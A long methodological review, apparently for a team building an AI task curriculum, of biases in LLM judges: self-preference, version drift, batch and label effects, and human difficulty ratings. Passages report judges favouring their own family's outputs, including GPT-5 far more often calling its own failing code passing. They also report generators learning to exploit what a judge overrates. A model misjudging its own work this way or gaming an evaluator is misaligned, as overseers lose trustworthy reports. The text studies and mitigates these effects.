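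Ansari and colleagues also compared scores and found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, even though it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. It could do both if it gave low scores to every model's answers. A team that compares two judges' raw scores for one set of tasks will therefore confuse a judge's overall severity with a preference for certain models.

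Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used people as the main standard of quality, unlike Ansari and colleagues or Roytburg and colleagues. They collected human preferences between pairs of answers in seven languages and measured how much more often each judge favoured answers from its own family than people did, relative to unrelated control judges. Self-preference appeared in nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with an answering model from its own family.

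### Crossing judges with families

In a crossed design, judges from several model families each score text from all of those families. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design with four families of open models. Larger models from each family compared answers from smaller ones, so judges assessed text from their own family but never text they had generated themselves. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

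The table shows the share of comparisons that each family won. It also gives two measures of a judge's preference for its own family, one relative to the same judge's support for other families and one relative to other judges' support for the same family.

| Family | Wins from its own judge | Wins from the other three judges | Gap between families, same judge | Gap between judges, same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
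| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

The gap between families mostly follows the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. It makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. Comparing judges on the same family's answers removes this effect, and Qwen and Yi then show the same preference.

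The preference also remained when checked against human verdicts, though the two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the items. The judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these pairs as ties, which may hide some of the preference. They did not test closed models, maths or code.

Judges may favour their own family partly because its wording is familiar. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to judges, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for this predictability cut the estimated preference by 61%, although the adjustment can't establish that predictability causes the preference. Chen and colleagues' experiment with style is consistent with this explanation. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in one style, the bias of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

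### Why some studies find no preference

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, 30 times. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

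After Chae, Kim and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, an average gap of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) only when they also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. Such judges can look biased when they aren't. A model that makes weak selections and scores everything about 5 will seem to favour itself, because the other judges give those selections lower scores.

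The absence of wording is one plausible reason for the different result, given the evidence on predictability and style. It can't be the whole explanation, because *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges on written answers and, after subtracting human scores, found that judges from three model families showed no clear preference for their own.

Self-preference probably also depends on whether judges compare outputs or score each one separately. Ansari and colleagues used rankings and Awuni and colleagues used pairwise comparisons, whereas both studies that found no preference used separate scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this directly and found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in scores. But scoring doesn't always remove the bias. In *Re-Search* (2026), where judges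 scored models on a questioning game, each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did.

An average can also hide differences between judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues found that the preference varied considerably from judge to judge, and in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harder on its own family than other judges were. A team therefore has to test its own judge instead of subtracting a published estimate of the bias.

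### Hiding names and adding rubrics

Hiding who wrote a text is easy, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own model family. Ansari and colleagues' judges showed this preference with the names hidden. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions reduced it slightly, by 0.09 positions out of 1.24.

Telling a judge that work is its own biases its scores more than naming the model that produced the work. When Chae, Kim and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, it scored 0.43 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, and the true source made no clear difference. A team should therefore remove any label that marks a task as the judge's own, including the implicit one when the judge has just written the task in the same conversation.

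Rubrics don't solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.26 positions without their five criteria and 1.22 with them. Pombal and colleagues tested objective criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written it. Part of this gap may arise because strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

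A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias in their experiments without removing it.

### From answers to tasks

These judges all rated answers, feedback, selections or conduct in a game, not the difficulty of tasks written by different model families, so applying the results to an automated curriculum is an inference. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A judge that favours familiar text may score it higher for "difficulty and complexity", but familiar problems may also be easier for the judge to solve, which could lead it to score them lower.

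Two studies come closer, because models wrote the questions. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better on maths tests they had written themselves, by about 10% of the average model's score. Wrong answer keys contributed about two thirds of this advantage, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The models' choice of questions and wording style accounted for the rest. This advantage affects solve rates rather than judge scores, and it is another reason to keep the generator's model family off the panel of solvers.

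Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts to be translated. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first. The scores rated the translations, not the difficulty of the texts.

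### Scores that choose the tasks

A judge's score becomes less trustworthy once a team uses it to choose tasks, even if the judge has no family preference. Suppose a generator produces four equally hard rewrites of each seed, and the team keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest of four errors averages about +1.03. The selected tasks will score about a point too high, so they will appear harder only because of how the team selected them.

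Rescoring the selected tasks with the same judge doesn't remove its consistent biases. A second judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. If the two judges' errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.5, the selected tasks will still score about half a point too high.

Rewarding a generator with the judge's score is riskier, because the generator can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed this up, but they didn't test it. The team needs a judge from another family that plays no part in choosing or rewarding tasks. The team also shouldn't keep adjusting its prompts until that judge's scores improve, because that would be using the judge for selection too.

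### A crossed test for the invented team

The invented team has a second generator, from an unrelated family, rewrite the same 400 seeds under the same instructions. Its own judge and an outside judge, from a third family, score both sets with the authors hidden. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Invented mean score | Family generator's rewrites | Second generator's rewrites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
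| Family judge | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Outside judge | 6.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

The outside judge also scores the family generator's rewrites higher, so they may really be harder. The estimated family preference is the difference between the two gaps:

(6.9 − 6.3) − (6.6 − 6.3) = 0.3 points

Subtracting within each row removes the judge's general severity, and subtracting one row's gap from the other's removes any difference in difficulty that affects both judges' scores equally. The team can calculate the result for each seed and average the results. If the 400 results have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.075 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45.

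The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The outside judge favours neither generator, and the family judge has no special liking or dislike for the second one.
- Both judges respond equally to other features, such as length. If the family generator writes longer tasks and only the family judge rewards length, the 0.3 includes length bias.
- Both judges spread their scores equally widely. If the family judge's scores are twice as spread out, a real gap of 0.3 on the outside judge's scale becomes 0.6 on its own, with no family preference at all.

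The team can check the last assumption by comparing the spread of the two judges' scores on the seeds.

Using the second generator's own judge as the outside judge would add two preferences together. If that judge favours its own family by 0.2 points, it will measure a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the calculation will give 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the sum of the two judges' preferences. Ansari and colleagues' figure of 1.22 positions is mildly inflated in the same way, because each outside judge also moved its own answer up and so pushed the others down. If every judge raises its own answer by *x* positions, the other seven drop by *x*/7 on average and the measured gap is 8*x*/7, so the true effect is nearer 1.07 positions.

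The team's rewrites scored 1.2 points above seeds padded to the same length. Subtracting the 0.3 leaves 0.9, assuming the judge favours its own family's text over the seeds as much as over the second generator's text. The team can test this assumption by having the outside judge score the padded seeds too. The comparison won't reveal a preference for model-written text over human-written text if both judges share it.

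## Keeping ratings comparable between rounds

A curriculum's average difficulty score can rise because the rater changed, even if the tasks got no harder. Suppose a team uses a model to score the seed tasks in March and the third-round tasks in June. If the provider updates the model in May, the update may account for part of the difference between the two averages. People's standards change too, often without anyone noticing. Any change over time in how a person or model uses the rating scale is called rater drift.

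A rater can change in severity, in spread or in what it attends to:

- A change in severity moves every score up or down by about the same amount.
- A change in spread bunches the scores together or stretches them apart.
- A change in attention gives some features more weight and others less. A judge might start to care more about the number of conditions in a task and less about the idea needed to solve it, so some tasks move up and others down.

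Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, express all three in one formula:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

A judge's score for a task can be modeled as *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *z* holds the judge's assessments of the task on several criteria, *w* holds the weight of each criterion, *b* is a constant, and *g* converts the total into a score. Raising *b* raises every total equally, and flattening *g* moves scores closer together. After a change in *w*, two tasks that used to tie can get different scores, so no table for converting old scores into new ones can be right for both. You can't tell from an average score which of these changes happened.

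### How people's ratings drift

People who mark many exam answers over several hours or days often become more severe or lenient. Some stay stable and others change gradually, according to *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022).

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* measured how examiners' scoring changed during clinical exams by embedding the same video performances at different points in the sequence. Examiners scored them 1.3 points (6.2%) lower late in the sequence than early. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have changed, but the result doesn't show whether they were tired or had raised their standards. Earlier studies had found scores rising during an exam as well as falling, so a team can't assume that scores will drift in a particular direction and correct for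 it.

Ratings also depend on raters' experience and the conditions they take into account. *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity*, a study of ratings in lawn-grass trials, describes new raters who take time to become consistent and experienced ones who give extra credit to grasses that do well in harsh conditions. Some raters compare each plot with the best plot imaginable, and others with the best that the conditions allow. Similarly, a reviewer who has spent a week on third-round tasks could start comparing them with each other and give a 5 to a task that would have earned a 7 in the first round, which would hide a real increase in difficulty.

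The items a rater has just scored can also affect the next rating. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast, in which a run of bad essays raises the next essay's score, from assimilation, in which it lowers that score. The paper found evidence of assimilation, and the clinical-exam study found no support for contrast.

Uto's statistical model estimates how severe each rater is in each period and links that estimate to the one for the previous period, since drift tends to be gradual. But if reviewers see only seeds on Monday and only rewrites on Tuesday, the scores alone can't show whether the rewrites are harder or the reviewers became more generous, so some tasks have to appear on both days.

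### Other tasks and labels in the prompt

An unchanged model can also give a task different scores depending on what else is in the prompt. Teams often put many items in one prompt to save money. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) had five small open models judge 2,000 items in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. For judging harmful comments and marking short answers, the new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions. Accuracy was nearly the same as when the models judged one item at a time, because the changes went in both directions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, the small models changed under 4%.

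Averaging over batches doesn't fully solve this. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict on 8–18% of the harder decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt, and tasks of uncertain difficulty probably count as ambiguous.

Scoring tasks one after another in a single conversation is also risky. In *AMEL* (2026), judges worked through 21 items with their earlier answers in view. When the items were mixed, the judges' answers showed no trend but leaned towards "no" overall. A second result is poor evidence of drift. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item when the items ran from clear "yes" to clear "no", but a perfect judge's share would have risen too. Scoring each task in a separate call avoids the problem.

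Labels can also change a model's ratings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They picked the earlier score at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect on scores for the one combination of model and task on which they tried it, though it improved accuracy in a separate classification test. They tested only low earlier scores, but a note that a task comes from the third round of an increasingly hard curriculum could plausibly raise its score.

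### What a new version does to the scores

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered a study in which 12 models marked student essays. The comparison of versions used 977 Portuguese practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, and each model marked every essay three times.

| Change of version | Change in mean score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
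| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one model family. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement doesn't.

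This seems to be because most of the judges were harsher than people, so a more lenient version came closer to the human scores and a harsher one moved further away. Llama went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below it, which left it about as far off as before. The result also depends on the measure of agreement. Sunkavalli used one that partly reflects severity. Simple correlation ignores severity, so a team that tracked only correlation would have missed the largest shift in the study, when Sonnet's average fell by 133 points and the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

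Zhang and Yang froze three pairs of open-weight models and had each version score machine learning research proposals from a set of 348, using the same prompt. Mistral Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1.

The 59% figure is less reliable than the 93%. The old version was so noisy that 38% of its top 30% changed when it scored the proposals twice. The paper's analysis of repeated scores attributes only 14 points of turnover to the new version, on top of an average of 20% between repeats, which implies a total of about 34%. The new version ties 86% of pairs, so the tie-breaking rule strongly affects which proposals reach the top 30%. This may explain the gap between 34% and 59%.

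The new Mistral version still wrote specific comments about each proposal and listed more faults in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its scores no longer distinguished between the two. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. Because the prompt's wording affects the scores, a team should treat a prompt edit like a new model version. According to *PromptOps* (2026), a prompt change that fixes known failures can cause new ones on cases the judge used to handle well.

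A small average shift in ratings can hide large changes. Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on average, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, compared older and newer models as reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an accepting score to 62% and Opus 5.5 to 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% under Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% under Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Neither newer model accepted a paper that the older one had rejected. The review form has a four-point scale, but the twenty models in the study's main comparison gave one of the two middle scores in 473 of 475 reviews, so a modest change in standards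 can flip many verdicts.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly. Their percentile estimates on 57 papers correlated at 0.73, compared with about 0.9 for two runs of the same version. The difference in strictness was hard to remove with instructions. On a smaller sample, the gap between the versions was 79 points even when the prompt stated that about 30% of papers are accepted.

Guo then tested whether the later version noticed different problems or only applied a stricter standard. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining criticisms. Replacing the earlier version's criticisms with the later version's lowered the share of papers accepted by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two versions as raters. Much of the change therefore came from what the judge wrote about a paper. Opus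 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

### Telling a changed judge from changed tasks

A team that continuously scores new material needs to know whether a change in the average score comes from the material or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method for companies that use a judge to monitor an AI product. The judge repeatedly scores an anchor set, which is a collection of items that stay the same.

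1. The team sets aside items that people have already scored. The judge scores them too, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
2. As new items arrive, the current judge regularly re-scores a randomly chosen anchor, for example one after every five new items.
3. A running total starts at 1. Each re-scored anchor multiplies it by 1 + λ × (new gap − original average gap), where the program sets λ before it sees the new score. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects changes in the other direction.
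4. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the team looks. For five scoring criteria there are ten totals, so to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%, the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100.
5. A separate alarm watches the scores of the new items.
6. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the new-item alarm sounds in that time, the verdict is that the product changed.

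The method works because a change in the product can't affect the anchors. It needs many anchors to detect a small change in the gaps, which Li rescales to run from 0 to 1. With λ = 1 and every gap 0.1 above the original average, the total grows by 10% with each anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. With every gap 0.05 above the average, it takes 95 anchors.

Li tested the method on a real judge update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twenty items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the new-item alarm responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a fairer test, and the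 method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

A curriculum team would need the new-item alarm to respond to rising scores. It would also need to know how much of the rise is real. When both alarms sound close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, even if the new tasks really are harder, so the team learns only that its scores aren't comparable.

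### A procedure for comparable scores

Most curricula have only a few rounds, and the team can avoid much of the problem by scoring them all together.

1. Fix the judge and record its exact version, prompt and settings. A model with downloadable weights is safest, because a provider can change or withdraw a hosted one. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study.
2. Have the judge score every round in one session, in random order, with one task per call. Remove round numbers, earlier scores and any sign that a task is a rewrite. Human reviewers should get the same mixture of rounds in every sitting, so that fatigue and practice affect all rounds about equally.
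3. Include the same anchor set whenever scoring resumes. It should cover the whole range of scores and include both long and short tasks, because an update may change length bias too.
4. After any change to the model or prompt, have the new judge re-score the old tasks. For 800 short tasks this costs little. When people are the raters, it may be practical only for the anchors.

The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100. Zhang and Yang suggest using about 24 anchors to diagnose the kind of change, provided the set includes clearly good and clearly bad examples.

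Anchors can still mislead if they differ from the tasks of interest. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors but by 0.73 on 220 other proposals. PromptOps also describes how a fixed judge's agreement with people can fall because the mix of cases changes. Anchors drawn only from the seeds can't reveal this, so the team should add anchors from each new round.

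Converting scores to percentiles can make different versions of a model agree more often. Guo found that the two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers when each accepted its own top 30%, compared with 32 when they used their raw ratings. But if a team calculates percentiles separately for each round, every round will have the same average, which hides any real rise in difficulty.

### When subtracting the shift is enough

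In this invented example, the team discovers that its judge was updated between scoring the seeds and scoring the third-round rewrites. The new version gives the unchanged seeds an average of 5.2 instead of 4.8, so 0.4 of the 2.1-point rise is drift and 1.7 remains. If the changes in individual seeds' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the drift is 0.3 to 0.5 with all 400 seeds, but would be about −0.1 to 0.9 with only 20.

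The new version of the judge scored both the seeds and the rewrites, so the 1.7-point difference between them doesn't depend on how the judge changed. Comparing the second and third rounds is harder. The old version gave the second-round tasks an average of 6.3, the new version gave the third-round tasks 6.9, and the team hasn't re-scored the second round. Subtracting the 0.4 points that the update added to the average seed's score leaves a rise of 0.2, but this correction is only accurate if the update raised scores near 6.3 by the same amount.

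The table shows three ways the seeds' average could have risen by 0.4. The last row assumes that second-round tasks shifted in the same way as seeds with similar scores.

| Invented mean score | Old version | New version, even shift | New version, bunched | New version, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of seeds | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Middle third | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Highest third | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
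| Rise from second round to third | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The same average shift can occur whether difficulty rose clearly or fell slightly. Subtracting the average is enough only if the shift is about equal across the scale. To check this, the team should sort the seeds by one set of the old version's scores and calculate the shift from a second set. If it uses the same set for both, some seeds will be in the top third partly by luck, their scores will tend to drop when they are re-scored, and the scale will seem compressed even if it isn't.

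If the scores have been compressed or stretched evenly, the team can fit a straight line that converts old scores into new ones. The anchors' scores must span enough of the scale to determine the line's slope. The old Gemma version gave all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, and the line that Zhang and Yang fitted to them made the mismatch on other proposals much worse. If nearly all the scores are now the same, as with Mistral, no line can recover the lost differences.

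A line also can't correct for a change in what the judge bases its scores on. Even a line that Zhang and Yang fitted to all the proposals in their main comparison explained under 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. If the old and new versions agree less on the order of the anchors than two runs of the same version do, that is a sign of such a change, and the team has to re-score the old tasks with the new version.

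The update also affects the team's earlier tests of length, because the old version scored the seeds and the new version scored the rewrites. The old version gave the seeds 4.8 when plain and 5.7 when padded to 140 words. The new version gave the rewrites 6.9 at full length and 5.4 when compressed to 60 words. It gives the plain seeds 5.2, so the gap between rewrites and seeds at 60 words falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If it also scores the padded seeds 0.4 higher, the gap at 140 words falls from 1.2 to 0.8. But it may treat padding differently, so the team needs to have it score the padded seeds before relying on the 0.8.

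## Collecting human ratings and using them to correct the judge

Scoring every round with the same unchanged judge makes the scores comparable, but the judge may still be wrong about which tasks are harder. Human ratings can provide an outside check if people are good at judging difficulty. Exam boards want to know how hard a question is before any student sees it, so they have studied for decades how well people can judge this, with mixed results.

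### Asking people and testing people

A team can ask people how hard a task looks, or have them attempt it and record how many succeed and how long they take. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) took the second approach with visual puzzles. Participants eventually solved 89.5% of the problems on average, but the median success rate on the first attempt was 69.4%. Because the puzzles look easier when later attempts count, a team has to decide in advance whether to count them.

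Rating a task takes less time than solving it, because the rater only has to read it. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, compared experts' ratings with students' results on six maths papers from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. The experts looked at two questions at a time and picked the harder one, and a statistical model turned their choices into a difficulty scale. More than 5,000 students took each paper. The correlations between the experts' scale and the students' average marks ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value.

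To show how informative such a correlation is, Benton estimated the difficulty of every question from the marks of a single randomly chosen student. These estimates were about as good as the experts' ratings, and estimates from five students were almost certain to be better. Benton also split one exam paper at random into two halves 100 times. In 28 cases, the half the experts rated as harder was easier. Random halves of one paper are usually similar in difficulty, so large differences between rounds of a curriculum should be easier to detect.

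The earlier studies that Benton lists have correlations from 0.18 to 0.84, but these partly reflect how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Adding a few questions like 2 + 3 to a hard exam raises the correlation without making the experts any better at ranking the rest. In one study with a correlation of about 0.8, predictions of a question's average mark had a typical error of 18.9 percentage points, compared with 16.9 in a study with a correlation of only 0.18.

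Some raters predict difficulty well. *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise* (Enright and Bejar, 1989) found that professional test writers were "quite good" at predicting the difficulty of analogy questions. Grocott et al. found a strong correlation between ten raters' judgements of 80 English questions and the results of about 46,000 Norwegian pupils. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), an AI review's difficulty ratings correlated at −0.83 with students' pass rates on 79 programming problems. A team can't assume that its own raters are this good, so it should have several people attempt some of the tasks and compare the ratings with the results.

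Experts also tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate that of hard ones, according to evidence cited in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020). If a team's experts do this, they will underestimate how much harder the rewrites are than the seeds.

Testing people can also mislead when different groups attempt different rounds, because one group may be more able. Bramley simulated converting a pass mark between two 60-mark exams, each taken by a different group of 90 students, with some shared questions to adjust for ability. When each group came from only three schools, the typical error for the lower pass mark was 2.5 marks, slightly worse than the 2.3 marks from simulated expert judgements with a correlation of 0.6. With randomly sampled students, the error from testing fell to 1.8 marks. The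 simulated experts didn't compress the scale as real ones tend to, so real experts would probably do worse. A team should assign people to seeds and rewrites at random, and nobody should attempt both a seed and its rewrite, since solving one helps with the other.

### How Evol-Instruct checked its judge

Evol-Instruct's validation used ratings alone. To check ChatGPT's scores, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and five "well-educated" annotators rate the difficulty of 600 sampled instructions. The table shows the average ratings. Alpaca is the set of original instructions, and ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared.

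| Instructions | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 4.63 | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Alpaca | 3.00 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
| Round 1 | 5.48 | 4.68 | 5.51 |
| Round 2 | 6.35 | 4.90 | 5.86 |
| Round 3 | 6.84 | 5.37 | 6.49 |
| Round 4 | 7.08 | 5.54 | 6.82 |
| Rise from round 1 to round 4 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 1.31 |

All three sets of ratings rise in every round, but GPT-3.5's ratings rise nearly twice as much as GPT-4's.

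The gap between ShareGPT and Alpaca was almost the same for GPT-4 (1.62) as for GPT-3.5 (1.63), so GPT-4's smaller rise can't be explained by a scale that is narrower throughout. GPT-4 may bunch only its higher scores, or GPT-3.5 may overrate its own rewrites. The rise in human ratings is closer to GPT-3.5's, which makes self-preference less convincing, unless the annotators and GPT-3.5 both rewarded something else, such as length. The ratings can't be used to tell which rise is right, because they don't measure how often anyone could solve the tasks.

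The first rewrite accounted for 2.36 of the 3.67-point rise in human ratings, or about two thirds. The three later steps added 0.35, 0.63 and 0.33 points. If each set supplied 100 instructions and the ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for each step would be about ±0.55 points, and only the 0.63-point step of the later three would be distinguishable from chance.

Xu and colleagues also drew 300 pairs of instructions and had ChatGPT and the annotators say which instruction in each pair was harder. They reported the agreement as kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

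κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When raters choose between two options and pick each equally often, they agree by chance on 50% of pairs. Under that assumption, the kappa of 0.68 among the annotators means they agreed on 84% of pairs, and the kappa of 0.66 between ChatGPT and the human majority means those two agreed on 83%.

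ChatGPT's kappa of 0.66 is close to the figure for people, but it measures agreement with the majority verdict of five annotators, which is more reliable than the single verdicts that people were compared with. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, a sixth person would agree with the majority at a kappa of about 0.8.

The choice of pairs also made agreement easier. Xu and colleagues picked the instructions at random from six sets whose average human ratings ran from 3.15 to 6.82. About 28% of such pairs would match an instruction from Alpaca, the easiest set, with one from another set. Only about 17 of the 300 would compare round 3 with round 4. If half of the pairs were obvious and raters agreed on 98% of those but only 70% of the rest, they would agree on 84% overall, for a kappa of 0.68, but kappa on the close pairs would be only 0.40. A team that wants to know whether its judge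 can compare a rewrite with its own seed has to calculate kappa on such pairs.

A judge can have a large bias even when it agrees with the truth on most items. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if a judge's yes-or-no verdicts are correct on a share *r* of items, its average verdict can still be wrong by as much as 1 − *r*. At 83% agreement, the error reaches 17 percentage points if all the disagreements go the same way.

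People may also share the judge's bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgement is an unreliable gold standard, partly because annotators have biases such as deference to authority. A longer task can look harder to someone who doesn't try to solve it. Xu and colleagues didn't match their pairs for length, so a high kappa can't rule out a length bias that the raters share with the judge.

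Human and automated measures of generated data can also disagree sharply. *AutoSynth* (Bi, Song and colleagues, 2025) used LLM judges to guide a search for better ways to generate teaching material. With human evaluators, methods designed by experts had win rates of 96–99%, compared with 40–51% for methods found by the search, but the search's methods did better on some automated metrics. Bi and colleagues suggest that the metrics capture qualities that people miss. Another explanation is that the search found features that LLM judges overrate.

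### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Even accurate measurements of human difficulty may not show what is hard for a model. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard the same puzzles were for people and for three models. Averaged over five kinds of puzzle, the correlation with human difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. But the results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. For GPT, the correlation with people was 0.85 on rook-placement puzzles and only 0.17 on sudoku, where the 95% interval ran from −0.32 to 0.58.

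Another approach is to predict a question's difficulty from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, did this for 60 models by training probes, which are simple linear formulas. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty derived from human results, but only 0.58 with difficulty derived from other models' results.

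Lugoloobi and Russell then followed one small maths model through GRPO training. The probes for human-derived difficulty mostly held steady or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty got worse, by up to half in some layers. After removing the general trend over training, the researchers found that the model's accuracy was higher when the human-difficulty probe was stronger and lower when the model-difficulty probe was stronger. They conclude that human annotations provide a stable signal of difficulty and that automated estimates become misaligned as models improve.

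The human and model labels came from different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label source. The human labels came from the AMC, a series of American maths competitions, and the model labels from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. If the AMC problems vary more in difficulty, that alone could raise the correlation, as in the exam studies. The AMC labels may also be less noisy. Lugoloobi and Russell followed only one training run per model, so the opposite trends may be partly due to chance. A fairer test would give the same problems to people and models and train a probe on each set of results.

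### A procedure for human ratings

In the following procedure, raters compare pairs of tasks because people seem to be better at ranking questions than at estimating how many students will answer them correctly. Comparisons also reduce the effect of rater drift, since a rater who becomes stricter is likely to be stricter about both tasks. Comparisons may also be more stable when models are the judges. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

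1. Draw pairs at random from those that passed the audit. Each pair consists of a seed and its own rewrite.
2. Recruit people who can solve tasks of this kind, and check by having them solve a few.
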